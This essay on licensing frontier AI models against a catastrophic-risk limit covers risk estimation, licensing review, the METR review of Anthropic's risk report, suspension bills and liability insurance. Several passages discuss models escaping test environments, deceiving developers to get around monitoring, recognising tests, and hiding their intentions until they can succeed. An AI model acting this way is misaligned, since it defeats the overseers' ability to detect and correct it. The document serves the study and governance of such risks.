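At the study's best estimate, the American fleet had a 22% chance of at least one such event by now, so its record is only weak evidence against the prediction. Worldwide, the best estimate predicts one event. Three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time, and five or more about 0.4% of the time. The 0.4% figure overstates the evidence against the study, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. On any of these counts, the best estimate looks somewhat optimistic, but the observed frequency is below the study's upper bound. Pools of used fuel are also a danger, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objected that plants' risk assessments leave them out.

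The Space Shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. The estimate was about 1 in 145 in a 1995 assessment for NASA. *Columbia* broke up in 2003, on the 113th flight, and the programme ended with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

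The shuttle's loss rate also depends on the period chosen. It was 1 in 25 flights up to and including the *Challenger* disaster and 1 in 110 afterwards, and the later rate is compatible with the 1995 estimate. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned to reassess the earlier flights, and put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last. For most of its early life, the shuttle had been far more dangerous than its managers believed, and 24 successful flights had not revealed this.

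### The certification method of Levy and Perl

The test that Levy and Perl propose for checking an AI system against a regulator's limit puts a statistical upper bound on one kind of failure, in which a small random change to an input makes the system give a wrong answer. In their example, an automatic braking system must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. The test has four steps:

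1. The tester takes a sample of images that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each.
2. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system was in its most favoured wrong answer.
3. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses the bell curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error.
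4. The tester averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

The third step lets the tester estimate a failure rate without seeing a failure, but it requires the tester to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution. The scores in the middle may fit a bell curve very well even when the extremes do not. Levy and Perl report that language models often fail the check for normality when the changes are typing errors, in which case the formal guarantee no longer applies. In one comparison the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but the system there gave the wrong answer about 6% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the method can accurately estimate a failure rate of one in a billion.

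The margin in the fourth step is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2*n*) for *n* images, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. They propose a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence. Even if every image had an estimated failure rate of zero, getting the margin that low would take about 2.3 billion billion images. The braking example is a proof of concept without measurements from a real system, so it does not show that anyone could meet the limit.

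Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks because they follow aviation in treating failures as random. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, and random sampling can easily miss a narrow weakness that they would look for. Much misuse also involves no error of this kind, since a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has answered correctly. The method could help certify a component, such as a filter that must keep recognising dangerous requests despite spelling mistakes.

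### Whether to use numbers at all

Some safety engineers would stop asking for these probabilities. Touzet and colleagues report that the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence because nobody can verify them. The programme requires observations, measurements or tests. Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. For AI, Navaie considers a target such as one in a billion badly defined, because there are no base rates, it is unclear how the systems could fail, and they keep changing.

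Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers who disagree about which practices make a system safest are already disagreeing about probabilities. They regard a calculation that shows little ground for confidence as useful information. They also criticise people who argue that because a probability of one in a billion can't be demonstrated, systems should be certified without demonstrating it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in some cases, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that when doing nothing is also a choice, there is no alternative to experts' rough probabilities.

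A licensing body has to decide, so the second group has the better case, but a high estimate deserves more trust than a low one. If a developer reports a 1% chance of catastrophe, the possible flaw in the first example changes the total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The same flaw makes a one in a million estimate 11 times as large. A regulator can therefore refuse a licence because of a high estimate, but needs evidence beyond a low estimate to grant one.

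### Ways to reduce the damage from a wrong estimate

The simplest precaution is to state a range with a degree of confidence, because more evidence rarely removes doubt completely (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The remaining doubt can greatly raise the overall risk. If a reviewer is 99.9% sure that a risk is below one in a million but doesn't know how high it would be otherwise, the overall risk could be as high as about one in a thousand.

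Near misses allow a partial check on an assessment. Ord and colleagues suggest comparing its predictions for smaller, more common accidents with what happens. For example, if a developer's assessment had predicted that a model would escape from a test environment once in 1,000 years, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been strong evidence against it. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI near misses are poorly documented, and also propose checking parts of an assessment with controlled trials, such as measuring how much a model helps novice hackers.

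Regulators can also commission competing models from separate teams. Jackson and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where combining several models gives better-calibrated probabilities than the raw forecasts do. Two teams may disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. But averaging several assessments that each omit some scenarios does not produce the upper bound that a risk limit requires.

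A safety margin works best when engineers build it into the system. Requiring the reported risk to be at most a tenth of the limit does little to protect against a flawed argument, as the first example showed. An engineer can make a beam stronger than its expected load requires, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable measure of stress. For AI, a margin could mean giving a model less access than assessors judged safe, so that an error in their assessment does less harm.

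The last precaution is a deterministic requirement, which applies however low the estimated probability is. Developers can prove some things about the environment a trained model runs in, even though they cannot yet prove much about how the model will behave. A regulator could require them to run the most dangerous tests on computers with no connection to any outside network. This also assumes that the engineers have found every connection, but an inspector can check that physically, for example by looking for cables.

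## Reviewing an application and deciding

A regulator has to grant or refuse a licence even when it cannot fully trust the risk estimate. The review procedure matters because it determines what evidence is available when the regulator decides. Salvador's 2024 plan, *Certified Safe*, sets out such a procedure step by step for a hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration.

### One application from start to finish

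Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. (The developer and its figures are invented, but the steps are Salvador's.) It first discusses the design informally with the agency and reports how much computation it plans to use. Because the training run would exceed 10²⁶ operations, the developer needs approval before it begins. The agency can also call in a model for review if it is slightly below the threshold or has an unusual design.

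The agency then sets up a board of its own senior officials and inspectors, together with independent experts in machine learning. This board follows the project through to the final decision. The developer sends it an application for training authorisation, which covers:

- the model's design and training data, and how the developer plans to deploy it
- a timetable for training, with the number of operations in each stage
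- predictions of the model's abilities at several points during training, with a range for each
- safety measures, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects
- the security of the data centres and of every other place where staff will store or use the model

The board examines the predictions most closely. For example, the developer might predict that a third of the way through training, the model will solve 40–50% of a set of hacking problems. If the board cannot verify the reasoning behind this figure, it is unlikely to authorise the training. The developer has reason to be accurate, because if it predicts too high, it pays for security it does not need, and if it predicts too low, the result could be a pause.

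During training, inspectors check that the developer is carrying out the run it described, and the developer tests saved versions of the model. If the model solves 65% of the hacking problems a third of the way through, for example, the developer must revise its predictions for later versions and, if they rise a lot, strengthen its security. The board can halt the training if it would not have authorised a model with the new predictions.

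Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on a certification basis, which sets out the requirements, and a plan for testing them. Salvador borrows both documents from aviation. Aircraft makers do this planning in a separate stage, but Salvador fits it into the months of training to save time. Aviation requirements are specific. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. By comparison, a requirement that a model must not help terrorists is vague until somebody decides which tasks to test, who will attempt them and for how long.

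When training ends, the developer runs the agreed tests. The agency verifies the results and decides whether the model meets each requirement, a step called the compliance finding. If it does, the agency issues a deployment card with the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe. The developer in the example might get permission to offer the model as a service but not to publish its weights.

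Salvador's board works from a list of requirements instead of a risk limit, but the list could include a requirement that the estimated risk be below a set limit. Touzet and colleagues suggest a compatible arrangement in which the developer builds the risk model, independent experts audit it, and the regulator compares the result with a limit set beforehand.

### What has changed since 2024

Under Salvador's proposal, a developer would base its predictions partly on scaling laws, formulas that relate the computation used in training to how well a model predicts text. Models now acquire more of their useful abilities in reinforcement learning, which those formulas do not cover. A board today should therefore expect wider ranges in the predictions and test more often in the later stages of training.

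Internal use has also become a bigger problem. Salvador's plan prohibits companies from using a model internally before certification, but developers now routinely do so, and this use may pose the greatest danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that for several kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use. A board would need to rule on internal use separately, before the full set of tests is complete.

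The plan also assumes that developers release a new generation of models every one to two years. But developers now update their models almost weekly, and the models' capabilities can grow a lot between reviews. METR (2026) reports that AI agents can recreate complex programs that would take people weeks to write. METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessing a single model at release. A regulator could do both by reviewing each licensed company at fixed intervals and conducting a special review for each major training run.

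### What the application should contain

A board that has to decide on tail risk needs evidence of five kinds:

| Part of the file | What the board should learn from it |
|---|---|
| Risk model | Which attacks and accidents could happen, how likely they are and how many people they could kill |
| Safety case | Why the developer believes that the risk is below the limit for the stated use |
| Security evidence | Who could steal the model, and how far a hired team got when it tried |
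| Test results | What the model did in every test, including those the developer abandoned |
| Grounds for reversal | Which findings would overturn the developer's conclusion |

The board should verify the test results. Salvador warns that an applicant might falsify data, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved. The board could repeat a sample of the tests itself and keep a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.

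The risk model and the safety case are easy to confuse because both deal with the same dangers. An analyst building a risk model starts with a hazard and works forward to the harm. The author of a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough and works back to the evidence for it. In the earlier event tree, a group planning an attack had a 9% chance of getting a stolen copy of the model. The analyst uses that figure as an input to the risk model, but the developer has to defend it in the safety case, perhaps by showing that no single employee can copy the weights and that a team hired to steal them failed.

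Touzet and colleagues want risk models to feed into safety cases and not be replaced by them, because a safety case does not try to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and severe each one is. A developer could write an excellent safety case about theft and never consider sabotage by its own staff. With a risk model but no safety case, the board would get a probability with little reason to believe it.

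The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because they would then look for different evidence and interpret the same evidence differently.

In 2006 a British Nimrod military surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only a few years old. The official inquiry found that the people involved had assumed the plane was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

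A licensing board can reduce the bias by requiring a second team, which gains nothing from approval, to write the case against the application. It also helps to require the developer to list, before testing starts, the grounds for reversing its conclusion. The limitations section of Anthropic's report comes close to such a list. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. To be useful in a licence decision, this would need a numerical threshold. For example, the report could say that its conclusion fails if the model behaves worse in more than 1 in 1,000 cases when it has no sign that it is being tested.

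### Deciding when the estimate straddles the limit

Suppose the limit is 5 in a million per year, as in the earlier examples. The board's experts think the model's risk is probably 2 in a million, but see a 1 in 4 chance that a flaw in the safeguards makes it 20 in a million. These figures are invented.

If the board judges the central value, the answer depends on which central value it chooses. The most likely value, 2 in a million, is below the limit. The mean is above it:

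0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 6.5 in a million

The mean is the better choice because it is the overall chance of a catastrophe given everything the board knows. If the board used the most likely value, the developer would have no reason to investigate the possible flaw.

The board could instead judge the application by an upper bound, such as the level that it is 95% sure the risk does not exceed. Here the bound is 20 in a million, so the board would refuse. The developer could pass by gathering enough evidence to bring the chance of the flaw below 5%, which is the work a regulator wants it to do. But an upper bound is dangerous as the only test of a tail risk because, like value at risk, it doesn't measure how far the risk could exceed it. If the risk had a 96% chance of being 2 in a million and a 4% chance of being 1,000 in a million, the 95% bound would be 2 in a million and the model would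 pass, even though the mean would be about 42 in a million.

The remaining option is to refuse until the evidence improves. To see what each mistake costs, suppose that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that the model would save 30,000 lives a year through medical research. If the true risk is 2 in a million, the model causes 16,000 expected deaths a year, so refusing it costs a net 14,000 lives a year. If the true risk is 20 in a million, it causes 160,000 expected deaths, so granting the licence costs a net 130,000 lives a year. Suppose also that the model will be obsolete in two years, and that a six-month study would reveal which risk is the true one. The expected results over the two years are:

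| Decision | If the risk is 2 in a million | If the risk is 20 in a million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant now, on the most likely value | 28,000 lives saved | 260,000 lives lost | 44,000 lives lost |
| Refuse for good, on the mean or the upper bound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse for six months, then follow the study | 21,000 lives saved | 0 | 15,750 lives saved |

Waiting is the best option here, but only because the study is reliable. If the study would clear a dangerous model more than about a third of the time, the board would do better to refuse permanently. A test that a misbehaving model can usually recognise would not be reliable enough. A refusal could also last indefinitely if the board doesn't say what evidence would change it, so the board should name the study it wants and set a date for deciding again.

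Whether waiting for the study saves more lives also depends on the model's benefits. If the model would save 100,000 lives a year, granting the licence at once would save a net 96,000 lives over the two years on average, slightly more than waiting. The mean risk would still be above the limit, so a board bound by the limit would have to refuse. This is a real drawback of a fixed limit. The advantage is that a developer cannot get around it by promising large enough benefits.

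A board should probably refuse whenever the mean is above the limit, and use an upper bound as an extra check on estimates that pass. Temporary refusal is best when a specific, affordable study could settle the matter.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No AI developer has yet been through such a procedure, but Anthropic's report of August 2026 resembles an application, and METR's review of it resembles a board's verdict. In the 186-page report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument had eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also claimed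 that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model was misaligned in ways the company knew about, or only in certain contexts.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but removed nothing.

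They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

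A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still reject the evidence for it, because the evidence may add little to what the reviewer already believed. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% sure that a risk is low. The developer's method always returns "low" when the risk is low, but also returns "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high. A result of "low" should then raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 92%.

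The reason for the agreement also affects how long it lasts. Reassurance based on a model's lack of some ability won't carry over to a more capable model, whereas good evidence about safeguards might. Given METR's findings, a licensing board could refuse the application, since the burden of proof is on the developer. Or it could grant a licence on the narrower ground of the model's limited abilities, valid only while tests show that they stay below a stated level. The second option seems more sensible if the board has good tests of those abilities, because it does not reward the developer for the weak part of its case.

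METR had separated the two questions before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. By November, METR agreed that this risk had been low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

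The November review was part of a much deeper investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. A government board could examine the same secrets under a legal duty to protect them, but it would have similar difficulty explaining its decision to the public.

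More access would not solve two problems that Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not usually make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A licensing law could address the second problem by prescribing the form of the application, but the first needs research.

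### Who should do the reviewing

| | Government reviewers | Private verifiers | The developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can draw on other safety agencies, but struggle to match AI companies' pay | Specialists, but few of them | Know the model best |
| Access | Can have legal powers to inspect, and secret intelligence about attackers | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Complete |
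| Speed | Often slow, especially if hearings are required | Weeks to months | Fastest |
| Independence | Independent of the developer, but open to political pressure | Depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss them | Weakest |

Private verifiers, which the proposed FRONTIER Act also provides for, look like a good compromise, but ensuring their independence requires care. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

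Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor, because a supervisor has the authority of the state, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive.

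METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments and publicly found them inadequate, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to developers to criticise them. But criticising a developer is less risky for a reviewer than stopping a product would be, and METR has never had the power to stop one. A law could fix the worst of the problem by having the regulator choose the verifier and collect the fee from the developer, and by forbidding the developer to dismiss the verifier.

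Self-assessment still gives reviewers useful material. Anthropic's report includes an assessment of its argument by Claude, the company's own AI model. That assessment may catch mistakes, but reviewers should not count it as independent when the risk under review is that Claude is misaligned.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, shows the danger of leaving too much of the review to the applicant's own employees. Its two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

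During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the plane's horizontal tail from 0.6 degrees to about 2.5, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the safety review did not know. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

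These reviewers had the skill and access that outsiders usually lack, but they worked for the company whose product they were checking. Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over who may act on its behalf and requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information. But it kept delegation because the agency could not do all the work itself.

An AI regulator will probably have to delegate some testing too. It could let a developer's staff run routine tests but keep control of the assumptions that decide the result, such as how quickly people would notice a misbehaving model and shut it down. It should also require the developer to report any change that makes the model more capable than the version under review. The staff who run the tests should have a direct, protected way to contact the board.

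## Conditions, suspension and cover for losses after a licence is granted

A licensing board approves a risk estimate for one model with particular uses and safeguards. Any of these can change soon after the board grants the licence. The licence therefore needs conditions that hold the developer to the assumptions in the estimate, and the regulator needs a way to stop the activity when an assumption fails. The law should also settle in advance who pays if a disaster happens anyway.

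### Conditions that keep the estimate valid

The most direct way to write the conditions is to turn each assumption in the developer's risk model into a duty. In the earlier event tree, groups planning an attack had a 9% chance of getting a stolen copy of the AI model, and about 20% got help by some route. If weaker security raised the chance of getting a stolen copy to 30%, about 38% would get help, and the added risk would nearly double without any change to the AI model.

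| Assumption in the estimate | Condition | What sends the case back to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the model only through the developer's service | No publication of the weights | A new kind of access, such as letting customers fine-tune the model |
| Thieves rarely succeed | A security standard, and regular attempts at theft by a hired team | A theft, or a success by the hired team |
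| The model rarely escapes from test environments | A prompt report of every escape | More escapes than the developer predicted |
| The model is the one the board examined | Notice of every update | A gain in ability above a stated margin |
| Attackers and defenders are no better equipped than before | An expiry date | The date itself |

The margin for updates must account for small gains adding up. Suppose only an update that improves the model by more than 10% requires a review, and each weekly update improves it by 2%. After a year the model would be 2.8 times as good, but no update would have required a review. The developer should therefore measure each gain against the last version that the board reviewed.

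The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier AI oversight bill, offers a usable model for incident reporting. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the police if lives were in imminent danger. These incidents include stolen weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, so developers would have to report many near misses. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would allow 15 days for reporting.

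American regulators initially licensed each reactor for 40 years, and nearly all reactors have received or applied for 20-year renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). An AI licence would have to be much shorter. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, attackers will have tools that can handle tasks eight times as long after one year. Expiry also returns the burden of proof to the developer, which has to make its case again, whereas the regulator has to find grounds to revoke a licence.

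### How one near miss changes the estimate

Suppose, with invented figures, that a board is 95% sure that a developer's containment is sound. If it is, the model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of escaping from a test environment, and the risk of catastrophe is 2 in a million per year. If the containment has a hidden flaw, the yearly chance of an escape is 1 in 2 and the risk of catastrophe is 40 in a million. The overall risk is:

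0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 in a million

This is below the limit of 5 in a million from the earlier examples, so the board grants the licence. Within a year the model escapes, but does no harm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw is now:

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

The overall risk rises to nearly 30 in a million, about six times the limit. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figures. Even if flawed containment led to an escape only once in 20 years, the probability of a flaw would rise to 21% and the risk to about 10 in a million.

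A first year without an escape would have changed the estimate much less, lowering it only from 3.9 to 3.0 in a million. After the escape, the developer would need more than five years without another to bring the estimate back below the limit. It could get there much sooner by finding and repairing the flaw and showing the board that the repair works. A licence should therefore state the predicted rate of each kind of near miss, and require a new review whenever the recalculated risk exceeds the limit.

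A year without reported escapes is evidence of safety only if the board would have heard about an escape. If the developer reported only one escape in ten, a year without reports would lower the probability of a flaw from 5% to 4.8%. A regulator has to punish concealment severely, but if it also punishes every honest report, developers will look less hard for near misses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, recommends compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation.

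They also describe a project in which insurers pooled malpractice claims against American anaesthetists and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other improvements in medicine probably contributed, but the project is good evidence that competitors can learn from one another's accidents.

### How suspension should work

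Revoking a licence can take months, so a regulator also needs a quick way to stop a model temporarily. No American law yet provides one specifically for frontier AI. The two House bills would, and they differ in almost every detail:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model hiding its actions from monitoring or unintentionally causing 10 deaths |
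| Notice | A chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent | None required |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | None |
| Burden of proof | On the government, at a hearing | Not stated |
| First appeal | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | A petition within 48 hours; no answer within five days counts as a refusal |
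| Court review | A district court, once there is a final order | An appeals court, within 60 days of the order |
| Restoration | Compulsory once the developer meets the stated criteria or the risk has passed | No procedure |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act protects developers better than the AI Kill Switch Act in most respects, but a developer might have to wait up to 45 days to challenge an order in court. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, though the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a developer go to court immediately, but an order could last indefinitely.

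Neither trigger fits a licence with a tail-risk limit. In the example, the escape raised the yearly risk to 30 in a million, which is far above the limit but hardly "imminent", so the Secretary of Commerce probably could not act on it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could, if the escape counted as an incident, but the Kill Switch bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers that attack, or that the test stopped being controlled once the model got out. The drafters should make clear whether the exclusion still applies after a model escapes from a test.

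The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. The FRONTIER Act would make its own orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could cite it to challenge some orders under the Kill Switch bill.

A licensing law could define a better trigger, because the licence already contains the limit and the predictions. The regulator would have to show that a stated event, such as an escape, had happened, and the developer would then have to show that the risk was below the limit again. Automatic expiry suits emergency orders against companies that need no permission to operate, but under a licence it could let a dangerous model restart because an official missed a date. It would be safer to set a deadline for the regulator to answer a request to lift the suspension. The FRONTIER Act also does this, giving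 the Secretary 14 days to answer.

Officials may also hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals or banks depend on. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of business deployments. The Kill Switch bill sensibly calls for officials to consider moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version, and a licence could require developers to keep such a replacement ready. A narrower suspension order may help, but only if the developer can carry it out. When export controls barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June, the company cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

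### What suspension cannot undo

Once a model's weights are public, a suspension order does not bind most of the people who can run it. An order under the FRONTIER Act extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep running the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to that person either, because it covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

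A regulator could still stop the developer from publishing a better version, but a board that allows publication should require enough evidence to justify a permanent decision.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Ordinary liability gives a developer no financial reason to prevent harm beyond its assets. In the earlier example, the company had $500 billion and the catastrophe cost $10 trillion.

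In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would hold developers strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. If a model did limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe, ordinary damages would cover only the harm done, so the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a misaligned system that reveals itself early and does little damage, when a shrewder one would have waited for a chance to escape human control.

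The arithmetic is simple in principle. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss. The punitive damages for a near miss should be:

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

The developer then faces an expected penalty of $100 million, equal to the harm it expects to impose on others, and it can afford the $10 billion. If the chance of a near miss were only 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $1 trillion, twice what the developer owns, and the deterrent would be half as strong as it should be. At one in a million, the deterrent would almost vanish. Weil accepts that the scheme would not work very well if developers expected warning shots to be rare. A model that hides its intentions until it can succeed is unlikely to produce a warning shot.

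Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. To address this, Weil proposes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the award depend heavily on elasticity, or how closely the two risks move together. The award should be large if the precautions that prevent a certain kind of accident would also prevent the catastrophe, and small if they would only make the accident less visible.

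*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability should be the main instrument because it deals directly with the fact that developers impose risks on others. Liability also has the advantage of not requiring official approval in advance. But a court would still need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, which a licensing board also struggles to do. A $10 billion penalty would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses that the board needs to know about. The two systems could work together if prompt reporting reduced the damages and the board revoked the licence of any developer that concealed a near miss.

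### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear scheme

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a narrower requirement, for only a few frontier developers and only specific catastrophic risks. An insurer that might lose billions has good reason to inspect a developer's safeguards. That benefit disappears if the developer can buy the policy from a captive, an insurer it owns. According to the 2025 paper, the largest AI firms are likely to do this unless the law forbids it.

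The most developed compulsory scheme is the American one for nuclear accidents, which dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The current figures, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), are:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
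| Industry payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed sum |

The first three layers come to about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, and at no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims could wait nearly seven years for the full amount. The largest payout so far, for Three Mile Island, was about $71 million. The scheme has never had to cover an accident like Fukushima, where damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

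Supporters say the scheme gives victims an assured source of compensation. Critics call the liability limit an unjustified subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of its worst accidents. The scheme's best feature for AI may be the second layer, which gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual insurer (one owned jointly by its customers). Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then declined sharply, though regulators had also tightened their rules.

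An AI mutual would have fewer members and much larger worst-case losses. If five developers each promised $50 billion, the $250 billion would cover 2.5% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developers might also not have the money when it was due, because a major AI disaster would probably lower the value of every AI company. The fund's main purpose would be to make developers monitor one another.

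### Why private insurers cannot cover the tail

Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling many policies. If claims are independent and moderate in size, 100 policies bring in 100 times the premium of one but need only about 10 times the capital in reserve. With a heavy tail, the worst year is usually the result of one enormous claim, and with *n* policies such a claim is *n* times as likely. If losses follow a power law with exponent *a*, keeping the same small chance of bankruptcy requires the insurer's capital to grow by a factor of roughly:

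*n*^(1/*a*)

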